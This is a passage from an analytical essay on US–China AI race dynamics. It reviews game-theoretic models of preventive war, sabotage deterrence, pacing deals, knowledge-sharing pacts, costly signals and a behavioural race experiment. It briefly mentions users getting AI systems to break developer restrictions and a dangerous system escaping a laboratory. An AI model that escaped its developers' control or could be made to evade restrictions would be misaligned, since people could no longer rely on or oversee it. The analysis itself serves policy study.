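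Suppose a leader and a laggard share something worth 10 a year for ten years. They are equally strong today, and a war would give everything to the winner but do 20 worth of damage to each side. The laggard can therefore expect 30 from fighting now, which is half of 100, minus the 20 in damage. An equal split would give each side 50, so both would prefer that to war. But both know that in a year the leader will have a weapon that makes it unbeatable, and can then take everything that remains. The most it can offer the laggard before then is the whole of the first year's 10. That is less than 30, so the laggard attacks, and each side can expect to end up 20 worse off than under an equal split.

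The leading state would promise to continue sharing, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was unbeatable. This is the power shift problem. An agreement not to build the weapon would solve it, as long as the lagging state could check that the leader was complying.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several kinds of breakdown to the same cause, a large and rapid shift of power. In the example, if the weapon were five years away, the leader could let the laggard take up to 50 in the meantime, and the laggard would have no reason to attack at the outset. The laggard would also accept the 10 on offer if war did more than 40 in damage to each side, because attacking would then be worth less than 10.

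A demonstration can make this problem worse by removing doubt. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may be unsure whether AI can give one country overwhelming superiority, whether America is about to get it, and whether America would use it to threaten the rival's survival. A convincing demonstration persuades the rival of the first two but leaves the third open. In one version of their model, a rival attacks if it thinks the chance that a dominant leader turns aggressive is greater than the harm from a war divided by the harm from being overrun. If being overrun would be five times as bad as a war, the rival attacks once it puts that chance above 20%. The leader can try to lower that estimate through reassurance, but the power shift problem undermines its promises.

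Katzke and Futerman fear that the option of a non-nuclear attack, such as the limited strike on data centres described above, makes war more likely, because a government may hope that such an attack will not provoke full retaliation.

Fearon's doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power rest on practical obstacles. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that nobody could realistically test a plan to destroy all of a country's nuclear weapons at once, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its computers off networks. If rival governments agree with him, they have no reason to risk a war over an AI project, but Mueller warned that they may not agree.

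History gives some support to each side. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first bomb test in 1964, but decided against it. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack led Iraq to begin a determined secret weapons programme, so a preventive attack can speed up a race.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

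Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state which sees a rival making a bid for AI dominance will sabotage it. The state could spoil the training of the rival's models, launch cyberattacks on its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Since every state knows this, none should make the bid. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the great powers. To keep it stable, they suggest that governments agree on which responses to expect, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see more of what they are doing.

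The nuclear comparison is weak in one respect. A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate, and if the threat works, it never has to act. Under the sabotage proposal, the threatened state has to act first, at a point nobody has defined, against a project it can barely observe. A training run for a dangerous model may look much like one for a harmless model. A government might strike too early because of a misleading demonstration, or wait for a clear one and act too late.

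Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, identifies two further difficulties. The leader can protect and hide its facilities, which makes sabotage less likely to succeed. Cyberattacks and assassinations may also be hard to trace, so threatening retaliation does little to deter them. The proposal could therefore lead to frequent covert attacks without much restraint. Experts also disagree about how likely preventive war is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range, and Mueller and his RAND colleagues at the low end.

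In a later essay, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja claim that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest reply that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether a state could deliberately build such trust.

### Cause and coincidence

Optimists can point out that both a race and arms control followed Sputnik. The United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear testing in 1963, banned nuclear weapons from orbit in 1967 and limited their long-range missiles in 1972. Satellites helped, because by 1972 each side could use them to photograph and count the other's missile silos.

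But fear of Sputnik is a poor explanation for agreements that came so much later. The missile limits took fifteen years, during which both countries built most of the weapons they later limited. The ban on weapons in orbit came sooner, but both countries gave up little by agreeing to it, since missiles on the ground were cheaper and easier to control. The test ban had other causes, including fallout and the Cuban missile crisis. If limits on AI took as long as the missile limits, the race would be over before they arrived.

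Pessimists face the same difficulty as optimists, because a build-up that follows a demonstration may have been coming anyway. To tell whether the demonstration caused it, historians would need to know what officials requested before and after the event and what they told one another in private. They would also need to include demonstrations that led to nothing. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and no great power responded with a national AI plan. Nobody calls that match a Sputnik moment, so a study of only the famous Sputnik moments would leave it out and find that demonstrations nearly always speed up the race.

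Comparing countries can help separate the mechanisms. If countries are responding to proof that the capability is feasible, allies and neutrals should increase their spending too, as South Korea did. If they are responding to fear of falling behind, rivals should react much more than allies. If domestic politics is the main cause, the money should go to projects that people were already promoting, including some that have little to do with the demonstration. Laboratory experiments that randomly assign who falls behind can isolate the effect of this fear, but not among people responsible for a country's survival.

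## The case that fear is not enough without a bargain and reassurance

A frightened government may agree to talk and still reject every deal it is offered. Knowing that a race is dangerous does not settle who should give up what, or whether the other side will keep its word once it is stronger. People who make this argument think alarm can start negotiations, but whether anyone signs depends on the terms.

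After the alarms of 2026, worries about catastrophe took AI to the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). China's official response to calls for a slowdown was hostile, but *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that Chinese technologists and policy experts, much like their American counterparts, were sceptical but did not reject the idea outright. Better terms might win over some of these sceptics.

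Any bargain would have to offer Beijing good terms. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, expects Beijing to be far less willing to constrain its own AI development than it was to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions. History may also discourage Beijing from cooperating. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist for the website Townhall recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the Americans and Soviets took to coordinate on nuclear weapons, and being told, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

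### Threatening to hold China back

In 2025 Goldstein and Salib argued that evenly matched rivals should call off the race. They returned to the subject in October 2026 with *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower development. By then the proposal under discussion was pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling", or holding back China's AI progress, to encourage a deal that binds both countries.

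Suppose, using invented numbers, that China values continued racing at 5, an equal pacing deal at 4 and a deal that freezes it in second place at 1. It will refuse both deals. If throttling would reduce the value of racing to 3, China should accept the equal deal but still refuse the unequal one. In this example, China agrees only if it faces the threat of throttling and is offered equal terms.

The threat may not be necessary. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is already the rational choice for each country. In the example, China would then have valued racing at less than 4 from the start. It would need assurance that the United States would comply, and a threat might make that assurance harder to believe.

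The threat works only if China also expects the throttling to stop once it signs. If China thinks the United States will hold it back anyway, the equal deal might be worth only 2 to it, and it would do better to keep racing even under throttling. Some Chinese analysts already see American policy this way. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the debate in Washington as being about maintaining American dominance and preventing China from catching up.

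In an essay on what the world might look like in 2028, Anthropic prefers a future in which the United States tightens export controls and defends its lead in computing power. It thinks engagement with China on safety is most likely to succeed in that future. Anthropic may be right about what would get China to talk, but to an official in Beijing that future probably looks a lot like the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse.

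China may also doubt that the United States would carry out the threat. Washington's main tool is its control over advanced chips, which it has used inconsistently. In 2025 it reversed course on Nvidia's H20, and later that year the Trump administration agreed to sell China more chips. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argued that America got little in return and that China did not want the chips. *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, described Washington as still choosing between making deals over its controls and enforcing them strictly, and said it would probably end up somewhere in between.

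Throttling may also become less effective with use. An earlier Rhodium note, *Back to the Future*, says that the Biden administration's controls "turbocharged" China's drive to become self-reliant. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that export controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading at all. That seems too strong, given Ahmed's report that American pressure could leave Chinese models further behind, but the threat of throttling is probably worth more now than in a few years. China can also retaliate. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in many electronic and military products.

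The United States could also slow down without waiting for China. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out that this would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. The effect depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying, and it would shrink as Chinese companies caught up.

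### Paying with knowledge

The state that is ahead (the leader) could offer something to the state that is behind (the laggard) instead of threatening it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not making bombs.

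In the model, two states build up knowledge of AI one discovery at a time. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. Each discovery brings some immediate benefit, and any discovery might produce "transformative AI", which ends the race with a lasting reward for the winner and a lasting loss for the other state.

Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it discovers something new, it gives the laggard one of its older discoveries, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing, or the laggard starts its own research, the race resumes and neither trusts the other again. The laggard gets tested technology without having to develop it, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Accidents are also less frequent because only one state is experimenting.

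Whether both will sign depends on the gap and on the value of ordinary discoveries:

- If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race, sometimes without any pact.
- If they are worth more, and the stakes of transformative AI are high, the gap must be neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is close behind would rather try to win, while a leader that is far ahead has too little to fear from a race to give anything away.
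- If they are worth a great deal, no gap allows a pact.

In one case Stafford and Trager computed, losing the race is four times as bad as winning is good. The pact then works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to share nothing. When they made losing only as bad as winning is good, the leader would refuse the pact at every gap, even though the laggard would always accept it.

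Higher stakes can therefore make this pact possible, whereas in the earlier worked example a bigger prize destroyed restraint. The leader makes concessions to insure itself against defeat, and it will concede more when defeat would be worse. A demonstration that made defeat or accidents look worse could therefore help the two sides agree. A demonstration that showed AI is already extremely useful, or that transformative AI is only a few discoveries away, would make the pact harder to sustain.

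If the leader pays the laggard in cash instead of sharing knowledge, the gap between them grows, because the laggard does no research and learns nothing from the leader. Suppose the leader will stop paying once it is five discoveries ahead, because a laggard that far behind would no longer bother to race. At a gap of four, the laggard knows that one more discovery will end the payments, so it starts racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and refuses to pay at four, which gives the laggard the same reason to race at three, and so on back to the beginning. Payments can survive if discoveries are so rare that even the last stretch of payments would continue for a long time. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because the laggard can always rejoin the race.

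Some pacts survive even if one side cannot monitor the other. A laggard may decide that secret research is not worth the cost and the risk that an accident would expose it. If the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, the leader can instead share something on a fixed schedule.

#### The nuclear precedent

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up the right to nuclear weapons. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of weapons technology. Many countries without the bomb objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and American intelligence had judged several of the objectors capable of building a bomb within a decade. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968 only after the superpowers had added guarantees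 of access to civilian nuclear technology.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963. It is unclear how much the bargain contributed to this. Some studies found that countries given civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, though one of them also found that treaty members were less likely to start a weapons programme. Many signatories also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. China has no such protector against the United States, so it would be taking a greater risk by cooperating on AI.

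China may also be too close behind the United States to accept such a pact. A laggard that near might well prefer to race, though nobody knows how many of the model's discoveries the 3% or 6% gap reported in 2026 represents. Throttling could widen the gap until China was willing to sign, but if the gap grew too wide, the United States would no longer have much reason to share anything.

China's aims might make an exchange easier. Kyle Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI as a practical tool and were not trying to achieve artificial general intelligence. If that is still true, China could agree not to pursue artificial general intelligence, which it does not much want, in return for technology it does want. The *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion suggests that at least some people near the leadership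 now take more powerful AI seriously, so they may want more in return for giving it up.

The pact's larger drawback, for anyone worried about loss of control, is that it restrains only the laggard while the leader continues towards the most dangerous technology. When the leader gets there, the laggard's threat to rejoin the race no longer has any effect. In the model the laggard simply bears the loss, because Stafford and Trager left out war and sabotage. A real government would want to know before signing what the leader intended to do once it had the technology.

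### Promises from a future superpower

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could answer that question. They use "restraint" to mean that the United States might build AI powerful enough to overwhelm its rivals but would commit not to use this advantage to threaten their survival, which is different from a restraint agreement. A rival that believed the commitment would have less reason to start a preventive war.

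The power shift problem, described above, makes such a commitment hard to believe. A country's good behaviour while it has equals is poor evidence of how it would behave if it had none. Penalties would also deter less, because a fine that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger.

Patell and Guest add that a state's intentions can change, which they call the "type shift problem". A new president may be more aggressive than the last, and the same president may become more aggressive once domination is within reach. A rival could therefore believe today's leaders completely and still fear future leaders enough to pass the 20% threshold for attack in the earlier example. Regular diplomacy can help a little by giving the rival fresh evidence of what the other side wants.

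### Four kinds of costly signal

A state can easily give assurances it doesn't mean, so Patell and Guest look for costly signals. They classify these signals using a scheme by the political scientist Kai Quek, based on when a state incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost.

| Signal | When the state pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The state avoids the cost | A public vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
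| Sunk costs | Now | None | Spending money and researchers' time on making AI systems follow that rule |
| Installment costs | Later | None | Funding the same research for years to come |
| Reducible costs | Now | The state recovers the cost | Placing AI chips in a country that can seize them if the promise is broken |

Sunk costs and installment costs fail to reassure a rival for the same reason. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 20, and dominating the world would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would accept a signal costing up to 20 if it prevented the war. The aggressive government would accept one costing up to 120, because it would both avoid the war and gain domination. It would therefore be willing to send any signal that the restrained government would, so the rival can't tell from the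 signal which kind of government it faces.

Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because they penalise a state for breaking its word. In the example, a penalty of 100 or more would stop even the aggressive government from exploiting its advantage. The rival could then rely on the government's promise without knowing which kind of government it faced.

A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country gained from it. Foreign governments could do little to a state that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say over first strikes (attacks designed to prevent retaliation), so that a president who ignored Congress would face worse political consequences. They doubt that damage to reputation alone would be enough.

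Chips held abroad would be a more tangible penalty. The United States could wait for a cash deposit to be refunded and attack the next day, but it could leave chips abroad indefinitely because its companies could keep using them remotely. The two sides would still have to agree on how many chips were enough, and an overwhelmingly powerful America might take them back by force. To do that, it would have to strike the country holding the chips at the same time as its main target, or the holder could destroy them. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

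### Making domination impossible

A state could instead remove its own ability to dominate, which Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee". It might build AI systems that could not design revolutionary weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks, or that always refused to. A rival that was certain of this would no longer have reason to fear those systems.

That certainty would be extremely hard to reach. Users have often found ways to make AI systems do what their developers had forbidden. The rival would need to check every advanced system it knew about and rule out secret ones. Even a system that refused to design weapons might make a scientific discovery that led to a weapon, or help build a successor that did not refuse.

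Patell and Guest also consider limits on weapons. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Its software would have to determine whether an attack had taken place, and both sides would have reasons to fool it. A simpler rule would be easier to trust. For example, a missile that switched itself off over the rival's territory would only have to track its own position.

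Their conclusion depends on what the rival already believes. If the rival is sure that the United States will gain overwhelming superiority and use it to threaten other countries' survival, reassurance is very hard and may need technical breakthroughs. If the rival is uncertain, several modest measures together may be enough to keep it from attacking. The promises might not have to last forever, because the rival may expect to catch up.

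### Showing power and promising restraint

A display of power removes some of the uncertainty that makes reassurance possible. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that AI can provide overwhelming superiority, a 50% chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 40% chance that the United States would then threaten the rival's survival. Multiplying these gives a 10% chance of such a threat, which is below the 20% at which the rival attacks. A convincing display raises the first two estimates to 90% and 80%. The rival thinks no worse of American intentions than before, but the chance of a threat to its survival is now almost 29%, enough for it to attack.

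Before the display, the rival would have had no reason to attack even if it thought the United States was 80% likely to turn aggressive. Afterwards, it attacks if it thinks that likelihood is above about 28%. The United States would then need to be much more reassuring just to avoid a war.

Steps meant to reassure rivals can also reveal power. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress fuller oversight of secret weapons programmes that draw on AI, but a rival might infer from this that such weapons were on the way. If the United States rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons, other countries might suspect that it had discovered something new and speed up their own programmes. Patell and Guest still think the oversight measures would be worthwhile, because a change in the rules is only weak evidence of overwhelming superiority.

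A threat persuades only if the other side believes that complying will spare it, so Goldstein and Salib's approach needs reassurance as well as pressure. If China refused, throttling would widen the American lead and make the power shift that China fears more likely. An equal pacing deal would reduce that fear, because neither country would be pulling away from the other.

The order of events also matters. A government that plans to reveal a frightening capability could first put chips abroad or offer a draft agreement, while its rival is still unsure how far ahead the government is. Bohr wanted to approach the Soviet Union early for much the same reason. The government could also reveal a failure of control and share the methods it used to fix it. This would show the rival a danger it might face itself and give it something useful, though the rival could still learn from the failure how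 capable the system was.

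## Is a race safer when each side knows how capable the other is?

A government that learns how capable its rival is may relax or hurry, and intuition doesn't reliably predict which. Several researchers have modeled this mathematically. In their models, a state can move faster by taking less care, but taking too little may cause a disaster that harms both sides. Knowing a rival's capability makes the race safer if it leads both states to take more care than they otherwise would.

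### Capability, safety and luck

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each starts with a capability x, made up of its money, talent and know-how, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. More safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is k = x − s. The winner then uses the technology, succeeding with probability s and otherwise causing a disaster.

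Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to both states. If its rival succeeds, a state gets 1 minus its "enmity", a number up to 1 that measures how much it minds losing. For a state with an enmity of 1, the rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The better performer does not always win, because research involves luck. State 1 wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

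where m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 in k wins 55% of the time at m = 2 and 88% of the time at m = 20.

Decisiveness (m) determines whether a state gains by cutting safety. Suppose two equally capable states have an enmity of 0.9 and have both chosen a safety level of 0.8. Each has an average payoff of 0.44. If one cuts its safety to 0.7, it gains a lead of 0.1. Its average payoff falls to 0.42 when m = 2 but rises to 0.63 when m = 20. In the second case, its rival then has the same reason to cut. Once both have done so, neither is ahead, each has an average payoff of only 0.39, and the chance of disaster has risen from 20% to 30%.

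They would not stop there. The table shows the chance of disaster once neither state wants to change its level of safety. It uses the same model and the same enmity, and assumes that each state knows both its own capability and its rival's.

| Gap in capability | Chance of disaster at m = 2 | Chance of disaster at m = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 54% |
| 1 | 5% | 4% |

In the decisive race, equal rivals give up almost all safety. A laggard a full point behind could not overtake a fully careful leader even by abandoning safety, so the leader can be careful without losing. In the less decisive race, equal rivals take no risks. A gap makes that race slightly less safe, because the laggard gives up some safety to make up for its weakness and may then win by luck.

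### When knowledge calms and when it inflames

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared three conditions. Under public information, each state knows its own capability and its rival's. Under private information, each knows only its own. Under no information, neither knows even its own, which might happen when nobody can tell which line of research will work.

Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as private information, where each state knows only its own capability. A state that cannot tell whether it is strong or weak does not know whether cutting corners would help it, so it cuts few. But governments usually know something about their own laboratories, and they learn about another state's from a demonstration, so the relevant comparison is between private and public information.

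A state that knows only its own capability can't respond to the size of the gap between it and its rival. It takes care if it is strong, because it expects to win anyway, and takes risks if it is weak. The worst case is a race between two weak states, because whichever wins will have taken risks. When information is public, so that each state also knows its rival's capability, the worst case is a race between two closely matched states, however strong they are. If capabilities are spread evenly over some range, there is a 1% chance that both states fall in the bottom tenth of it, but a 19% chance that the gap between them is less than a tenth of the range. Public information is therefore more dangerous when a race is highly decisive and capabilities vary widely.

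As races become less decisive, public information goes from being more dangerous than private information to being safer. Close rivals who know they are close cut corners to gain a small lead. When luck matters more, a small lead helps little, and both quickly become careful. Under private information the winner is usually well ahead, so a little more luck hardly changes anyone's chances and the states adjust slowly. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with an enmity of 0.9, the ranking changes at m = 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

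This qualifies an older, more pessimistic result. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used nearly the same model for teams building AI, but the better performer always won, which is equivalent to infinite decisiveness. They concluded that teams are safest when they know nothing, and called the danger a "curse of too much information". They also found exceptions when enmity, or how badly each team would take losing, was low. For two teams with capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1.5 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give a 50% chance of disaster under private information and 52% under public information. At an enmity of 0.5, the chances are 33% and 30%, so public information is safer. In this example, the level of enmity affects the risk much more than whether the teams know each other's capabilities.

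### Decisiveness can change

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be less decisive when the technology is new and more decisive once people know how to build it. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody knew how much a given effort would help. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast the remaining work accurately, and it drastically increased its spending.

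Besides revealing the gap, a demonstration could likewise convince a rival that a known method works and that further effort will bring results, which amounts to a higher m. The demonstration might then both reveal the two states' positions and push their race into the range where knowing them is dangerous. This goes beyond the paper, in which m is fixed and both states know its value.

The difficulty is greatest when the rivals are close in capability, as American and Chinese AI companies were according to the 2026 estimates given earlier. Roussel and colleagues also found that a race is the most likely outcome when the rivals are nearly equal, unless the states consider losing control bad enough.

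When Emery-Xu and colleagues changed the model so that the loser could also cause a disaster, both states took less care, because a state's caution did less to protect its own victory and partly benefited its rival. This assumption seems realistic for AI, since a dangerous system could escape from either country's laboratories.

### Four cases from the Cold War

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of knowledge with four historical cases:

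- **A small gap in public view.** Before Sputnik, President Eisenhower had not been in a hurry to launch a satellite. Afterwards he gave priority to Vanguard, a delayed satellite project. The United States launched its first satellite within four months, though through a separate Army project.
- **A large gap in public view.** Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries without nuclear weapons could see how far behind they were and did not try to catch up.
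- **A small gap that stayed hidden.** South Africa began a secret nuclear weapons programme in 1971 and had built six bombs by 1990, without setting off a race.
- **A large gap that stayed hidden.** In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the missile build-up described earlier followed. By 1961 America had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

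The cases fit the model less neatly than this arrangement suggests. South Africa had no similarly strong rival likely to race against it, so the absence of a race is weak evidence that secrecy helps. All four cases are also mainly about how fast states built things, while the model is about how much safety they gave up.

In the missile case, Washington was responding to a false claim as well as a lack of information. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a credible disclosure of Soviet capabilities might have prevented the build-up. That is plausible, since the disclosure would have shown that America was ahead, but Khrushchev had little wish to reveal this.

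### A hostile laggard with a chance

The states in that model make a single choice. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets states wait. Their knowledge of the technology grows in steps, partly by luck, and each state can always see how much the other knows. In every period, each state decides whether to use the technology or wait until it understands the technology better. The most powerful version a state can build gives it the best chance of winning but also the greatest chance of causing a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without risk.

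A laggard may be unwilling to wait that long. Suppose it is certain to lose if it does nothing. If it uses a crude version now, it has a 40% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 49% chance of achieving nothing, in which case the leader wins. If the laggard values a win at 0, a disaster at −1 and a loss at −0.8, the gamble is worth about −0.5, which is better than losing, so it should gamble. If it values a loss at only −0.2, the gamble is worth about −0.21, which is slightly worse than losing.

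The most dangerous laggard is therefore one that hates to lose and is just capable enough to have a chance. If it catches up, the risk of disaster falls, because it can now get the same performance from a version of its AI that it understands better. If a weaker or less hostile laggard catches up, the risk rises, because it had stayed out of the race and now joins. The leader may also take more risks, to win before a reckless laggard causes a disaster. Roussel and colleagues describe a related case where the leader pauses out of fear and the laggard races on because it sees an opening.

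In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, by contrast, close rivals are the most dangerous when the race is highly decisive. The results differ because a distant laggard has almost no hope in such a race, whereas in the model of Stafford and colleagues its crude version can work however far ahead the leader is. A demonstration that reveals a gap should therefore calm the laggard only if the gap looks too large to close. A country with China's resources is unlikely to see a lead of several months that way.

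Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one example with low enmity, both states use the most powerful version they can build at every stage if each use carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, each waits until it has mastered the technology. An improvement that reduced the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. A larger improvement would help, and so would a small one if the states were already using the most powerful version. This complicates the earlier suggestion that a government could reveal a failure of control together with its remedy, because a partial remedy might persuade a cautious rival to go ahead.

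### Pacing when rivals can respond

Neither of these models includes a state that slows down only if its rival does too. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, studied this possibility after the heads of several AI companies called for pacing. Their players are profit-maximising firms, though they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

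Each firm chooses how fast to develop its technology, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change speed at any time. The capability frontier is the more advanced firm's level of technology. A safety threshold, which represents the level that safety researchers and institutions can handle, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm's technology does at full speed. While the frontier is above the threshold, and only then, a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good can happen at any time. The rate at which such a disaster arrives, called the hazard, may grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold.

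Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's profits by 40% a year, and that its rival developing at full speed lowers them by 20%. Suppose also that safety advances half as fast as full-speed development, and that the hazard is the same however far the frontier is above the threshold. If both firms start at the threshold, two outcomes are possible: both race, or both limit their speed so that the frontier never passes the threshold.

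- **Hazard below 10% a year.** Pacing cannot last. When both firms race instead of pacing, each one's profits grow 10 percentage points a year faster, which more than makes up for the danger.
- **Hazard between 10% and 20%.** Racing and pacing are both stable. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone, as in the stag hunt described earlier.
- **Hazard above 20%.** Pacing is stable and unrestrained racing is not. A firm with even a slight lead controls the frontier, and it would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

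Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If the threshold rose at three-quarters of full speed, the two cut-offs would fall to 5% and 10%, because a firm that paced itself would give up less growth.

States may care more than firms do about relative position. If a player lost 35% a year to a rival's progress instead of 20%, the lower cut-off would fall from 10% to 2.5%, because two players advancing side by side would gain little from the race. The upper cut-off would stay at 20%. Stronger rivalry would therefore allow pacing at lower levels of danger, but it would also widen the range in which mutual suspicion could still cause a race. The model also leaves out war and sabotage, which states have to consider.

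#### Hidden progress

AI companies often have stronger models than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay before a firm can see its rival's progress. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can race in secret for the length of the delay, and it keeps the lead even after its rival discovers the breach and starts racing too.

In the example above, with future profits discounted at 30% a year, pacing survives a delay of about six months if the hazard is 11%, and about three years if it is 15%. The firms can tolerate more secrecy when the danger is greater, because cheating would start a race they have more reason to fear. Pacing can survive any delay if the hazard is above the upper cut-off, but fails even with full openness if it is below the lower one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

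More knowledge always helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it sometimes does harm in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. Emery-Xu and colleagues study what happens when a state learns how strong its rival is before making its only choice, while Fudenberg and Koh study how soon a firm can detect that its rival has sped up, and respond. A demonstration shows how strong a rival is on one day. To pace themselves, rivals need continuing information about each other's speed, which a single demonstration can't provide.

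Even this kind of openness can backfire if the rivals do not trust each other. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can stop but never restart. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, racing until disaster can be stable, because a firm that stopped would wait too long for its rival to follow. In a second version of the model, each firm suspects the other of being a type that never stops. Both race to disaster if trust is low, while two rational firms will very probably stop if it is high. At levels of trust in between, either outcome is possible, and faster news can at first make stopping less likely. A firm that expects to learn quickly of its rival's stop would rather let the rival stop first, so both may end up waiting. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when news is faster still.

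### An experiment on falling behind

Models assume that players calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave. They recruited participants online and paired them as heads of rival technology companies. In each round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a £2 bonus, but a winner who had chosen unsafe development risked a setback that would take away everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had always chosen unsafe development.

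The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time in the group with the lowest risk and 56% in each of the other two. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that people would be more careful at 90% risk than at 60%, but participants were not. Participants' general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

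The clearest other pattern the researchers found was that people responded to their rivals. Among participants who had just played safe, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.9, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so being one step behind would raise a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to 57%. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers did not adjust for players' first moves. Among participants whose own last move had been unsafe, the effect of being ahead disappeared or reversed. The effect of a player's position is also hard to separate from the player's character, because people get ahead in this game by choosing unsafe development.

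The experiment has two drawbacks as a test of whether knowledge makes a race safer. Every player could see the rival's moves and progress throughout, so there was no uninformed group for comparison. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so nobody had to weigh a shared danger. The experiment still suggests that people match a rival's recklessness, so a demonstration that makes a state look reckless may encourage its rival to be reckless too.

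### Doubt about the demonstration and disagreement about the danger

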